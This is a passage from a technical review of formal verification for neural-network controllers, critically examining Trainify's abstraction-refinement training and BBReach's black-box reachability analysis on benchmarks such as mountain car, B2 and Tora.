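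The reverse does not hold, as the mountain car shows. Suppose the car starts at rest. The position update p′ = p + v leaves it in the same place for one step while its velocity changes. Without the velocity, this step becomes a transition from the starting position interval to itself, so K̂ contains a path that stays there forever. AF (p > 0.45) then fails in K̂ whatever the network does and however narrow the position intervals are. Since Trainify proved this property, it must have used the full model if the car started at rest. That would fit the description by Jin and colleagues, who intend the second abstraction for systems with many dimensions.

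For a simple safety property such as AG (p > −1.2), checking the smaller model gives the same result as checking the full one. The program adds transitions only from boxes reachable from the start, so every position interval that a path in K̂ visits belongs to at least one reachable box. The second abstraction speeds up the model check but doesn't reduce the number of successor computations, because Trainify has to build the full model before merging.

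### Which boxes Trainify splits

In Trainify, a counterexample is a box where the property is violated, rather than a whole path. The obvious way to refine this box is to halve it in every dimension, which gives 2ⁿ pieces in n dimensions, or four for the mountain car and 16 for CartPole. If all the pieces keep failing, five rounds of halving split one CartPole box into more than a million.

Trainify avoids this growth by halving only the dimensions that appear in the properties it is checking. For a CartPole property about cart position and pole angle, each split produces four pieces, and five rounds produce at most 1,024. In Jin and colleagues' mountain car example, if AF (p ≥ 0.45) fails in the box [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02], Trainify replaces the box with [0, 0.1] × [0, 0.02] and [0.1, 0.2] × [0, 0.02], leaving the velocity interval unchanged.

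This rule assumes that the model needs more detail in the dimensions that appear in the property. The 2021 CartPole experiments give some support for this, since narrowing the intervals for the angle, which appears in the safety property, closed most of the gap in reward. But a variable can determine whether a property holds without appearing in it. For example, whether the car reaches the hilltop depends heavily on its velocity.

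### A loop that splitting the position cannot remove

The box in this example shows how the rule can fail. The following calculation is not in the Trainify paper, but it uses the paper's dynamics and its example action of 0.001, a push to the right. As calculated for the 2021 method, this box is its own successor, which produces a spurious violation of AF (p > 0.45). The table shows what happens when the box is narrower in one dimension and the action stays the same:

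| Position | Velocity | New position | New velocity | Own successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.22 | −0.0015 to 0.0189 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.12 | −0.0015 to 0.0186 | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.22 | −0.0014 to 0.0189 | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.1001 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.1201 | −0.0014 to 0.0186 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.00125 | 0 to 0.2013 | −0.0015 to 0.0002 | Yes |
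| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.000625 | 0 to 0.2006 | −0.0015 to −0.0004 | No |

Splitting the position never removes the loop. The slowest car in the box has velocity 0 and does not move, so the new position range always includes the old one. The velocity range is 0.02 wide and shifts down by at most 0.0015, so the new range still overlaps the old one. Further training would not help either. In the standard task, the force is −0.001, 0 or 0.001, and together with gravity it changes the velocity by at most 0.0035 per step, which is less than the width of the range.

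Splitting the velocity does work. Everywhere in the box, the velocity falls by at least 0.00106 per step. Once the velocity intervals are narrower than this, every car drops into a lower interval at its next step. Five halvings are enough, reducing the width from 0.02 to 0.000625. As long as the network gives the action 0.001 in all the pieces, the pieces cannot form a larger loop among themselves either, because every arrow leads to a lower velocity.

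A tighter shape than a rectangle would also help. Jin and colleagues mention octagons, which take twice as much effort to compute. An octagon also bounds the difference p′ − v′, so it keeps part of the link between position and velocity that a rectangle discards. In this example,

p′ − v′ = p − 0.001 + 0.0025 cos(3p),

which is always at least 0.00106 above the lowest position in the box. A car that stays in the box has v′ ≥ 0, so its p′ − v′ cannot exceed the highest position. If the position interval is narrower than 0.00106, these two conditions contradict each other and the loop disappears. With octagons, splitting the position alone would therefore be enough here.

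Trainify did prove AF (p > 0.45), so its final model cannot have contained a reachable loop of this kind. Its velocity intervals may have been narrow enough to prevent such loops, either from the start or after splits for the other mountain car property, which does involve the velocity. Alternatively, the car may never have reached the boxes with such loops. But this second explanation cannot apply to the starting boxes if the car began at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, as in the standard task. In that range the velocity changes by less than 0.002 per step, so a starting box with a velocity interval wider than that would be its own successor under any of the three actions.

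### Real and spurious counterexamples

Classical CEGAR tests whether a counterexample is real before it refines anything. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, extend this test to systems with continuous variables. Let S₀, S₁, … be the sets of concrete states in the successive abstract states of a counterexample, and succ(R) the set of all successors of states in R. The program computes

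R₀ = S₀, Rₖ = succ(Rₖ₋₁) ∩ Sₖ.

Rₖ contains the states that a real run can reach after following the path for k steps. If one of these sets is empty, the counterexample is spurious. The program then splits each abstract state on the path into the part that the replay reached and the rest, and deletes the arrow that no real run can follow.

Trainify omits this test and refines every counterexample as if it might be real. Jin and colleagues explain that checking whether a bad state is reachable would require knowing its initial state, and the abstraction identifies only the box containing that state. This reason is not fully convincing, because the classical test tracks sets of states and doesn't need a single initial state. The test would work on the loop above, because every real car leaves that box within 19 steps. Replaying the counterexample would require only the dynamics, since the action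 in each box is known.

For continuous systems, the program can usually compute only an over-approximation of the successors. Clarke and colleagues point out that the test may then fail to recognise a spurious counterexample.

Trainify would still benefit from the test, because it responds to both real and spurious counterexamples with a split and more training, although the two need different remedies. The mountain car's valley is lowest at p = −π/6, about −0.524, where gravity does not pull the car either way. If the network applies no force in the box that contains this point at velocity 0, a car at rest there stays forever. This loop is real, and only a different action can remove it, because however often Trainify halves the box, one piece will still contain the resting car. Removing the spurious loop between 0 and 0.2 requires narrower velocity intervals or a tighter shape, but no training.

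### Why the loop may never end

Even the classical method may run forever on an infinite system, because there may be no finite abstraction that settles the question. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle about strings of the letters M, I and U. Starting from MI, a player may add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The goal is to determine whether the player can ever produce MU. There are infinitely many strings, but tracking the number of I's modulo 3 is enough to decide. The first abstraction has one group for remainder 1 and another for remainders 0 and 2. The move from MI to MII leads into the second group, which also contains MU, so verification finds a spurious path to MU. Separating remainders 0 and 2 removes this path. Doubling turns remainder 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, and the other rules leave the remainder unchanged,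 so remainder 0 never occurs. MU has no I's and therefore has remainder 0, so the player can never produce it.

The rules stay fixed in this puzzle, as they always do in the classical method, so a violation that a split has ruled out cannot return. Choosing the split is difficult even for finite systems. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given spurious counterexample is NP-hard. Their algorithm chooses a split that always removes the counterexample but may be finer than necessary. Trainify's halving at the midpoint does not guarantee that the counterexample is removed.

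Trainify also changes the controller. The network reads the bounds of a box, so splitting the position interval [0, 0.2] changes its input from (0, 0.2) to (0, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.2). The action may change even before training resumes. Further training then adjusts weights that all boxes share, which can change the actions in boxes that passed the previous check. Removing one counterexample may therefore introduce another elsewhere, and the loop may never end. If it does end, the proof is valid because the last check covers the final controller on the final boxes.

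Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, also apply CEGAR to a neural policy, but they keep the policy fixed and refine only the abstraction. This avoids having to verify a policy that changes with each refinement, but refinement alone cannot repair a policy that is actually unsafe.

Jin and colleagues accept that unnecessary splits lead to more rounds of training and verification, but argue that the finer boxes improve the controller's performance. Their 2021 experiments support this only in part, since finer grids made little difference in Pendulum. Trainify also splits boxes where a property fails, which may not be where a more precise action would earn more reward. A drawback of smaller boxes is that a disturbance is more likely to push the state into a different box, where the network may choose another action.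 Zhang reports a proof that the probability of staying in the same box rises with box size.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, object that Trainify subdivides the states but has no mechanism to keep the network from taking unwanted actions. Their rival tool changes the reward when a property fails. In Trainify, a split lets the network choose different actions in the two halves of a box, but the reward still has to favour the right ones. It does so for AF (p > 0.45), because the car loses a point for every step before it reaches the hilltop, but it does not directly encourage keeping the velocity above 0.02 near position 0.2.

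## What Trainify's experiments showed and what its proofs cover

Jin and colleagues presented Trainify in August 2022 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, with tests on six control tasks. The mountain car, Pendulum and CartPole had already appeared in the 2021 paper. The other three, B1, B2 and Tora, are small systems that serve as benchmarks for reachability tools. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, give their dynamics as follows, where a dot marks a rate of change and a is the action:

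B1: ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = ax₂² − x₁

B2: ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = a

Tora: ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = a

B2 is the system on which Polar's error bounds grew so fast. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, and the controller has to bring the cart to rest by turning the arm. Jin and colleagues set nine properties for the six tasks:

| Task | Properties |
|---|---|
| Mountain car | The car eventually passes p = 0.45; its velocity exceeds 0.02 whenever its position is within 0.05 of 0.2 |
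| Pendulum | The angle always stays within ±90° |
| CartPole | For n steps, the cart stays within ±2.4 and the pole within ±0.21 radians |
| B1 | The state eventually enters the goal region; x₁ and x₂ always stay within ±1.5 |
| B2 | The state eventually enters the goal region; x₁ and x₂ stay within ±1.5 until then, or forever if it never does |
| Tora | For n steps, x₁ and x₃ stay within ±1.5 |

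Jin and colleagues trained ten network configurations, each both with Trainify and with the same learning algorithm without boxes. Pairing each configuration with the properties of its task gives 16 cases. Trainify cannot build a Kripke structure for the networks trained without boxes, because their action varies within a box, so Jin and colleagues checked these networks with the Taylor-model tool Verisig 2.0. They also simulated every controller for a fixed number of rounds and counted violations.

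### Sixteen proofs against eight

Trainify proved the property in all 16 cases, and the simulations of its controllers found no violations. Verisig 2.0 proved 8 of the 16 for the ordinary networks. In the table, "2 × 16" means two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the last column counts violations by the ordinary network:

| Task | Network | Property | Trainify's check | Verisig 2.0 | Violations |
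|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | Hilltop | 26.8 s | Proved, 45.5 s | 0 |
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | Velocity | 5.9 s | Not applicable | 0 |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | Hilltop | 29.1 s | Proved, 3,709 s | 0 |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | Velocity | 7.1 s | Not applicable | 0 |
| Pendulum | 3 × 128 | Angle | 1.2 s | Not applicable | 0 |
| CartPole | 3 × 64 | Limits, n steps | 3,266 s | Not applicable | 12 |
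| B1 | 2 × 20 | Goal | 89.0 s | Proved, 4.6 s | 0 |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | Limits | 5.3 s | Proved, 4.6 s | 0 |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | Goal | 66 s | Proved, 28.2 s | 0 |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | Limits | 3.8 s | Proved, 28.2 s | 0 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | Goal | 1.2 s | Unknown, 4.8 s | 27 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | Limits | 1.3 s | Not applicable | 0 |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | Goal | 1.3 s | Unknown, 55.3 s | 23 |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | Limits | 1.7 s | Not applicable | 0 |
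| Tora | 3 × 100 | Limits, n steps | 1,132 s | Proved, 1,271 s | 0 |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | Limits, n steps | 1,242 s | Proved, 6,829 s | 0 |

Two of the eight missing proofs are the "unknown" results for B2, where the region Verisig 2.0 computed overlapped the goal but also extended beyond it. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra part may come from over-approximation. But in simulation the two controllers missed the goal in 27 and 23 runs, so the property is false for both and no sound tool could have proved it.

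In the other six cases, Jin and colleagues got no result from Verisig 2.0 because, they write, it does not support the properties. But it can handle the kind of property tested for Pendulum and CartPole, since it proved similar limits for B1 and Tora. It cannot handle the networks in those two cases, because they use ReLU. The remaining four cases involve conditional properties, such as the mountain car's minimum velocity near position 0.2. A reachability tool could in principle check this one over a bounded number of steps by treating every state near 0.2 with a velocity of at most 0.02 as unsafe.

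Verisig 2.0 therefore proved every property it could process, except where simulation showed the property to be false, so the score of 16 to 8 is little evidence of which verifier is more precise. The score does show that Trainify accepts more kinds of networks and properties, and that its training produced controllers that meet their requirements in three cases where ordinary training did not. Jin and colleagues do not give the number of simulation rounds, so the failure rates behind the 12, 27 and 23 violations are unknown.

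When Trainify proves that B1 always stays within its limits, the proof covers runs of any length, whereas Verisig 2.0's proof covers only a bounded number of steps. It is unclear, however, whether one Trainify controller satisfies both properties of its task. The loop is supposed to continue until all properties hold, but the published results give a separate training time for each property under Trainify, such as 306 and 302 seconds for the small mountain car network, and only one per network for ordinary training. This suggests that Jin and colleagues trained a new controller for each property.

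### How long training and checking took

Trainify's check was faster than Verisig 2.0's in five of the eight cases that both tools proved. The gap was largest for the mountain car network with 200 neurons per layer, where Trainify took 29 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 3,709. Verisig 2.0 was faster for the small B1 network, proving that the system reaches its goal in 4.6 seconds, compared with 89 for Trainify.

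Network size explains much of this pattern. Verisig 2.0 carries a Taylor model through every neuron at every control step, so going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer made its mountain car proof about 80 times slower. Trainify runs the network only once per box, and the rest of its check does not use the weights, so the same increase added only 2 seconds. For Tora, going from 100 to 200 neurons per layer made Trainify about 10% slower and Verisig 2.0 more than five times slower.

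Verification time also barely changed with network size in tests of a related method. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, start from a conventionally trained network and sample its actions at five states in each box. They then assign the whole box the most frequent action, sampling further if no action clearly leads, or the average if actions are continuous. Verifying the resulting controller took 2,567 seconds for a mountain car network with 16 neurons per layer and 2,574 seconds for one with 200. Building the transition graph took far longer than model checking, so the total time was proportional to the number of boxes visited.

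The number of boxes still depends on the task, the starting states and the property. Trainify took about 17 times as long to prove that B1 reaches its goal (liveness) as to prove that it stays within its limits (safety). For the mountain car, proving liveness took more than four times as long as proving safety. A likely reason is that liveness proofs need smaller boxes to exclude spurious loops, although B2 shows no such difference.

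These times are averages per iteration, and Jin and colleagues do not report how many iterations each case took, so the times do not give Trainify's total time. For the large mountain car network, one iteration took 453 seconds of training and 29 seconds of checking, while ordinary training followed by Verisig 2.0 took 4,150 seconds in total. Trainify was faster overall if it needed at most eight iterations. For the larger Tora network, the limit is four iterations. In four of the eight cases that both tools proved, including the small B1 network's goal property, Trainify was slower overall even if it needed only one iteration.

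The Trainify paper describes a check after every episode, but an iteration seems to be longer than one episode. The small mountain car network took 306 seconds to train per iteration, about as long as the 297 seconds for ordinary training, so each check more likely followed a full round of training.

Training with Trainify took 2% to 5% longer on the mountain car, 54% longer on Pendulum, and more than twice as long for the larger Tora network. The larger B1 and B2 networks trained faster with Trainify. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra time to looking up the box for each state and describe it as slight, which fits the mountain car but not Pendulum or the larger Tora network.

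The speed of Verisig 2.0 also depends on the hardware and the controller. Ivanov and colleagues verified a mountain car network with two layers of 200 neurons in 1,241 seconds on 40 cores and 4,311 seconds on one. The 3,709 seconds in the Trainify experiments are closer to the single-core time, even though the workstation had 32 cores. For a B1 network of the same size and type as the small one in the table, Ivanov and colleagues needed 38 seconds, while the table lists 4.6. Newer tools would also change the comparison. Wang and colleagues added a dedicated treatment of ReLU to POLAR-Express, which cut the time for one ReLU benchmark from the original Polar's 7.1 seconds to 1.8.

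### Rewards

To measure performance, Jin and colleagues ran each controller for 100 episodes and averaged the total rewards. Higher numbers, including negative numbers closer to zero, are better:

| Task | Network | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | −112 | −116 |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | −110 | −111 |
| Pendulum | 3 × 128 | −131 | −133 |
| CartPole | 3 × 64 | 500 | 500 |
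| B1 | 2 × 20 | −120 | −120 |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | −117 | −118 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | −29 | −26 |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | −27 | −24 |
| Tora | 3 × 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | 50 | 50 |

Trainify did better in four cases, equally well in four and worse in two. Both losses are on B2 and amount to about 12%. Jin and colleagues call the differences almost negligible and attribute them to floating-point errors, but rounding errors are normally far too small to turn −26 into −29. Chance differences between training runs and the restriction to one action per box are more plausible causes. The published averages have no measure of spread, so the cause can't be determined from them. For the same reason, the gains of one to four points on the mountain car and Pendulum are weak evidence that boxes improve a controller.

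On B2, the reward also doesn't measure what matters most, which is whether the controller always reaches the goal. The ordinary controllers earned more reward on average than Trainify's but failed to reach the goal in 27 and 23 simulated runs, whereas Trainify's are proven to always reach it.

In CartPole, too, a high average score did not guarantee that the controller would avoid violations. The standard task gives one point per step and ends after 500 steps, so an average of 500 means the pole stayed up in essentially every episode. The ordinary controller averaged 500, but the separate simulations found 12 violations. If Jin and colleagues used the standard limit, these violations must have occurred in other runs, which may have been longer or started from different states.

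Larger networks earned slightly more reward on the mountain car, B1 and B2 tasks, whichever way Jin and colleagues trained them. The researchers conclude that a designer who uses Trainify can enlarge the network to improve performance without slowing verification.

### Noise

Jin and colleagues also tested how well the controllers cope with noisy states. They added normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each state variable, and raised σ through 200 levels. In the mountain car, each level added 0.0005 to σ, so σ was 0.025 at level 50 and 0.1 at level 200. They ran each controller 20 times per level and recorded the average reward and its spread.

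All controllers got worse as the noise increased, but the rewards of Trainify's controllers fell more slowly when σ was fairly small. Jin and colleagues explain that a small error doesn't change the action if the noisy state lies in the same box as the true one. They also report, without giving figures, that larger boxes made the controllers more robust, which fits Zhang's result that larger boxes are more likely to contain the perturbed state.

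The protection is weakest near the border of a box. However small σ is compared with the box, an error moves a state just inside the border across it almost half the time, and the network may then give a very different action. If the true state is equally likely to be anywhere in the box and σ is a tenth of the box's width, an error in one variable moves the state out of its interval about 8% of the time. With four variables, as in CartPole, the state leaves its box about 28% of the time. Larger boxes make crossings rarer, but the actions on either side of a border may then differ more.

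The noise experiment measured rewards, and Trainify's proofs do not cover noise. The 2021 method let users widen each successor rectangle to account for disturbances. Trainify's published algorithm has no such step, so its proofs assume that the controller always knows the exact state. Adding the step back would be easy, but the wider rectangles would touch more boxes, and some of the 16 proofs might fail.

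### What a proof assumes about the system

Jin and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and deterministic. A proof about Tora, for example, applies only to a frictionless cart that follows the equations exactly, so it does not cover a real cart whose spring is slightly stiffer than the model's.

Time also has to advance in discrete steps. The mountain car's dynamics are already defined this way, but B1, B2 and Tora change continuously. Jin and colleagues' 2021 paper describes the usual conversion, an approximation that multiplies the current rate of change by the step length h and adds the result to the current state. Without any control, B1 circles the origin at a constant distance. With h = 0.1, the approximation increases that distance by 0.5% per step, or about 64% after 100 steps. This error would make a safety proof harder than necessary. For a system such as ẋ = x, the approximation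 instead understates the growth, giving 10% per step when the real system grows by 10.5%.

A proof about discrete steps also does not cover the time between them. The system could leave the safe region after one step and return before the next. Reachability tools for continuous systems avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach throughout each control interval.

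The grid covers only a bounded part of the state space. The mountain car's position and velocity have fixed limits, but the cart's velocity in CartPole and all the variables in B1, B2 and Tora can in principle grow without limit. If a successor rectangle extends beyond the grid, the part outside touches no box, so it gets no arrow. The model would then omit what happens to a run that leaves the grid there, and the model checker would not check it. The proof is therefore valid only if no reachable rectangle extends beyond the grid, or if the program adds an extra state for everything outside.

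Each proof also holds only for a certain set of starting states, which Jin and colleagues do not specify for these experiments. In Pendulum, the task description has the pendulum start at a random angle and swing up, but a pendulum that starts below the horizontal violates the ±90° limit immediately. The proof can therefore only cover starts in the upper half, which leaves out most of the swing-up.

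For CartPole and Tora, Trainify's guarantees cover only the first n steps, and the paper does not give n. In the policy-extraction paper, Jin and colleagues used boxes 0.01 wide in each dimension for Tora and reached their limit of one million boxes after 24 steps. Trainify may have used larger boxes and so covered more steps. Its CartPole proof allows angles of up to 0.21 radians, which is closer to the standard limit of 12° than the 0.22 radians allowed by the 2021 proof, but the 2021 proof covered runs of unlimited length.

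### Why the numerical optimiser matters

The proofs also depend on numerical optimisation. Trainify uses SciPy, a general library for scientific computing, to find the bounds of each successor rectangle. The soundness theorem in the Trainify paper covers only the step that drops unused dimensions. The link between the real system and the boxes depends on the 2021 proof, which requires exact minima and maxima.

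SciPy's standard optimisation routines do not guarantee that they find the best value. They start at some point, move in a direction that improves the result and stop when no small step helps. This local search is reliable when the new value rises or falls steadily with every variable, but it can stop too early when the dynamics are nonconvex, with several peaks and valleys. SciPy's global routines search more widely, but they do not guarantee the best value either.

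The mountain car provides a simple example. Suppose the box is [−0.2, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] and the action is 0.001, so the new velocity is

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p).

Suppose a search for the largest v′ follows the slope from the centre of the box, where p = 0. The curve is flat there, so the search raises v to 0.02 but leaves p unchanged, and it returns 0.0185. The true maximum is about 0.0189, at p = −0.2 and p = 0.2. If the grid has a line at 0.0187, the model lacks an arrow for a move that a real car can make, so a property could pass the check even though the real system violates it.

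A search stuck at p = 0 could also explain part of the mistaken velocity interval in the paper's example, but not the wrong sign of the force. There is no evidence that an optimiser error affected any of the 16 results. The simulations found no violations, but they could easily miss a rare one.

Interval arithmetic would close this gap. It replaces each variable with its whole interval, and each operation with one that returns an interval containing every possible result and rounds the endpoints outwards. In the example, 3p lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so its cosine lies between about 0.825 and 1. The new velocity then lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189, which is the true range apart from rounding.

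The result is looser when a variable occurs more than once, as x₁ does in a discrete version of B2, where its new value is x₁ + h(x₂ − x₁³). The model may then get extra arrows, which can make a proof fail but cannot make a false property pass. Splitting the box into smaller pieces for the calculation or using Taylor models reduces the excess.

A second remedy would keep the numerical evaluation and add a safety margin. When Wang and colleagues approximate an activation function by a polynomial, they measure the error at evenly spaced points and add a margin based on the function's steepest possible slope and the spacing of the points. Trainify could bound its successor rectangles in the same way, although the number of points would grow quickly with the number of variables. Either remedy would change only how the program draws the arrows and leave the training unchanged.

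## BBReach: computing reachable states without looking inside the network

Trainify's model has two sources of imprecision unrelated to the network. It describes the system only at discrete time steps, and it rounds every successor rectangle out to whole grid boxes. BBReach avoids both by replacing the model checker with reachability analysis in continuous time. Tian and colleagues released it as a preprint in November 2022 and presented the final version at the verification conference VMCAI in London in January 2024.

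BBReach's developers describe it as the first black-box reachability analysis for systems with neural controllers. The verifier queries the trained network for actions but never analyses its weights. Polar and Verisig 2.0 are white-box tools that bound the network's calculation layer by layer.

### The grid as a layer of the network

In BBReach, the grid is the first layer of the network after the input. For n state variables, this abstraction layer has 2n neurons, two for each variable. A variable feeds its own two neurons with weight 1 and all the others with weight 0. Instead of ReLU, the two neurons for variable xᵢ apply the functions

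lower(xᵢ) = Lᵢ + ⌊(xᵢ − Lᵢ) / dᵢ⌋ · dᵢ

upper(xᵢ) = Lᵢ + ⌊(xᵢ − Lᵢ) / dᵢ⌋ · dᵢ + dᵢ

where Lᵢ is the lower end of the variable's range, dᵢ is the width of its intervals, and ⌊z⌋ is the largest whole number that does not exceed z.

Suppose both variables of the benchmark B2 range from −2 to 2 and the intervals are 0.1 wide. For x₁ = 0.17, the distance from −2 is 2.17, and dividing it by the interval width gives 21.7. Rounding down to 21 gives a lower bound of −2 + 2.1 = 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.2. In the same way, x₂ = 0.23 gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.3. The trainable part of the network therefore receives (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) for every state in this box.

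This look-up takes one division per variable, so BBReach does not need Trainify's R-tree. The layer still slows training somewhat. LinCon, the group's next tool, uses the same layer to choose a linear control law for each box. Tian, Zhi and colleagues report in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* that training on four tasks took 6% to 30% longer than with ordinary networks.

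BBReach treats only the part of the network after the abstraction layer as a black box. It requires that layer and must be given its grid, because otherwise it could not infer the action in one state with certainty from the action in a nearby state. BBReach therefore cannot check a network trained in the usual way, without an abstraction layer.

### One control step

Between two decisions of the controller, the action stays constant while the state changes continuously. At the start of each such control step, the program holds one or more boxes that together contain every state the system can be in. These boxes can have any position and size and need not line up with the grid. The program then does four things:

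1. It cuts each box along the grid lines, so that every piece lies inside a single grid box.
2. It runs the network once for each piece and reads off the action.
3. It encloses all solutions of the differential equations that start in the piece, under that action, until the end of the control step.
4. It merges neighbouring boxes among the results and passes them on to the next step.

Tian and colleagues use the box (0.15, 0.25, 0.15, 0.3) as an example, which means x₁ from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.3. With grid lines at every multiple of 0.1, the lines x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.2 cut it into four pieces. The following calculation takes these pieces through one control step of 0.2 time units under the dynamics of B2, ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = a. The actions are assumed values of a plausible size, and the bounds on x₁ are rounded outwards:

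| Piece (x₁ × x₂) | Action | x₁ after the step | x₂ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15–0.2 × 0.15–0.2 | −0.9 | 0.161 to 0.221 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| 0.2–0.25 × 0.15–0.2 | −1.1 | 0.206 to 0.265 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| 0.15–0.2 × 0.2–0.3 | −1.1 | 0.167 to 0.236 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| 0.2–0.25 × 0.2–0.3 | −1.3 | 0.212 to 0.281 | −0.06 to 0.04 |

For x₂ the calculation is simple, since the action shifts the whole interval by 0.2a. The equation for x₁ has no such simple solution, so BBReach encloses it with a Taylor model. Differentiating the equation once more gives a polynomial of second order in the time t:

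x₁(t) ≈ x₁ + (x₂ − x₁³)t + ½(a − 3x₁²(x₂ − x₁³))t²

On the right-hand side, x₁ and x₂ are the values at the start of the step. For the first piece, the error after 0.2 time units is below 0.0002. It is this small because the action a is a known number, whereas in Polar's run on the same system the action had an error interval that soon grew large.

The Taylor model also covers the time between two decisions, which Trainify's proofs leave out.

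The example also shows how much rounding to grid boxes enlarges the reachable region in a Kripke structure. The first resulting rectangle has an area of 0.003, but it touches four grid boxes with a total area of 0.04. Trainify would continue from all four boxes in full, a region 13 times as large as the rectangle that BBReach continues from.

### Merging neighbouring boxes

If the program kept the four rectangles separate, it would have to cut them again in the next step. The first and third cross the lines x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0, so each yields four pieces. The fourth yields two, and the second stays whole because it lies within one grid box, which makes 11 pieces in total. At this rate, there would be about 36,000 pieces in the tenth step and more than 10²¹ in the fiftieth. The number can grow faster in higher dimensions, because with n variables a small box around a grid corner touches 2ⁿ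 grid boxes, or 64 with six variables.

Most of this work is redundant. All 11 pieces lie in the same four grid boxes, and many of them overlap, so the program would compute almost the same successors several times. BBReach therefore replaces neighbouring boxes with the smallest box that contains them. Merging all four rectangles gives

0.161 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.281 and −0.07 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.08.

The grid cuts this box into four pieces, so the number of pieces stays the same from one step to the next.

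Merging two boxes adds no states if one contains the other, or if they have the same interval in every dimension but one and overlap or touch in that one. In all other cases, the merged box includes states that neither box contains. Here its area is about 30% larger than the area the four rectangles cover together. The extra area includes a corner where x₁ and x₂ are both low, and no run from the starting box ends there.

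The program then carries the extra states into the next step along with the real ones, so the excess can build up. In B1 without any control, the states circle the origin, and a square turned by a small angle no longer fits into an upright square of the same size. After a control step of 0.2 time units, the upright square around it has to be about 18% wider, so the width grows more than fivefold in ten steps. If the program keeps many small boxes instead, each overshoots only in proportion to its own size, and the outline of the whole set grows far less. A controller that pulls the states together can offset the growth, but merging everything at every step would be a poor choice for a system that mostly rotates.

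Polar handles this problem better because its polynomials track how later states depend on the initial state across many steps. BBReach loses that information whenever it turns a result into a box. BBReach's advantage over Polar should therefore be greatest where the network causes most of the overestimate.

Merging can also make a proof fail. If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a box around both groups contains the obstacle. The program must therefore merge only boxes that are close together. Allowing larger gaps between merged boxes makes the computation faster but less precise.

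### Why no real run escapes the computed sets

The soundness proof is by induction on the control steps. The starting set contains every permitted initial state by definition. Now suppose the real state s at the start of a control step lies in one of the program's boxes. The pieces cover that box completely, so s lies in one of them. That piece is inside a single grid box, and the abstraction layer gives the network the same input for every state in a grid box, so the action the program computed for the piece is the one the controller takes in s. The Taylor model contains every solution that starts in the piece under this action, including the one from s. Merging only enlarges boxes, so the next real state lies in one of the next boxes.

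The proof treats the network as an arbitrary function of the grid box, so it holds for any architecture and any weights, whether or not training visited the box.

Rounding errors can put a state on the border between two grid boxes into the wrong box. The intervals are half-open, so x₂ = 0.3 belongs to the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. But in double-precision arithmetic, (0.3 + 2) / 0.1 comes out slightly below 23, and the layer rounds it down to 22. The controller then acts as if the state were in the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. A verifier that places the borders by exact arithmetic would use the wrong action for states on this line. It can avoid the problem by extending each piece slightly across the grid lines, though the pieces then overlap a little more.

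BBReach uses the computed sets to check reach-avoid properties, which require the system to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. To prove such a property, it must show that no enclosure touches the unsafe region and that all boxes lie inside the goal region after some number of steps. If no box touches the goal region within the allotted steps, the controller has definitely failed.

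### Seven tasks and 28 networks

Tian and colleagues tested BBReach with 28 networks on seven tasks with two to six state variables. The tasks were B1, B2, Tora, three more small benchmarks called B3, B4 and B5, and ACC, an adaptive cruise control that has to keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front. They compared BBReach with two white-box tools, Verisig 2.0 and Polar, on running time and tightness, which is how closely the computed sets fit the states that simulated runs reach. They report that BBReach was significantly faster and gave significantly tighter sets, and that their networks earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks.

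The tools analysed different networks, which is an unavoidable weakness of the comparison. BBReach needs the abstraction layer, but Verisig 2.0 and Polar cannot process it because they require continuous activation functions and the layer's output jumps at the grid lines. Tian and colleagues therefore trained one set of networks with the layer for BBReach and another without it for the other two tools. The experiment compares two complete processes of training and verification, so it does not show how the verifiers would differ on the same controller.

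Two networks for the same task can steer the system along different paths to the goal, and one path may be much easier to enclose than the other. Tian and colleagues observe in the LinCon paper that the results of white-box tools can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their weights.

Independent measurements show how well the rivals can do on other networks. Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 on all seven systems. On a single thread and without ReLU, POLAR-Express is identical to the original Polar, so their figures also describe the tool in Tian and colleagues' comparison. These are the results for networks with the smooth activation function tanh:

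| Task | State variables | Control steps | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
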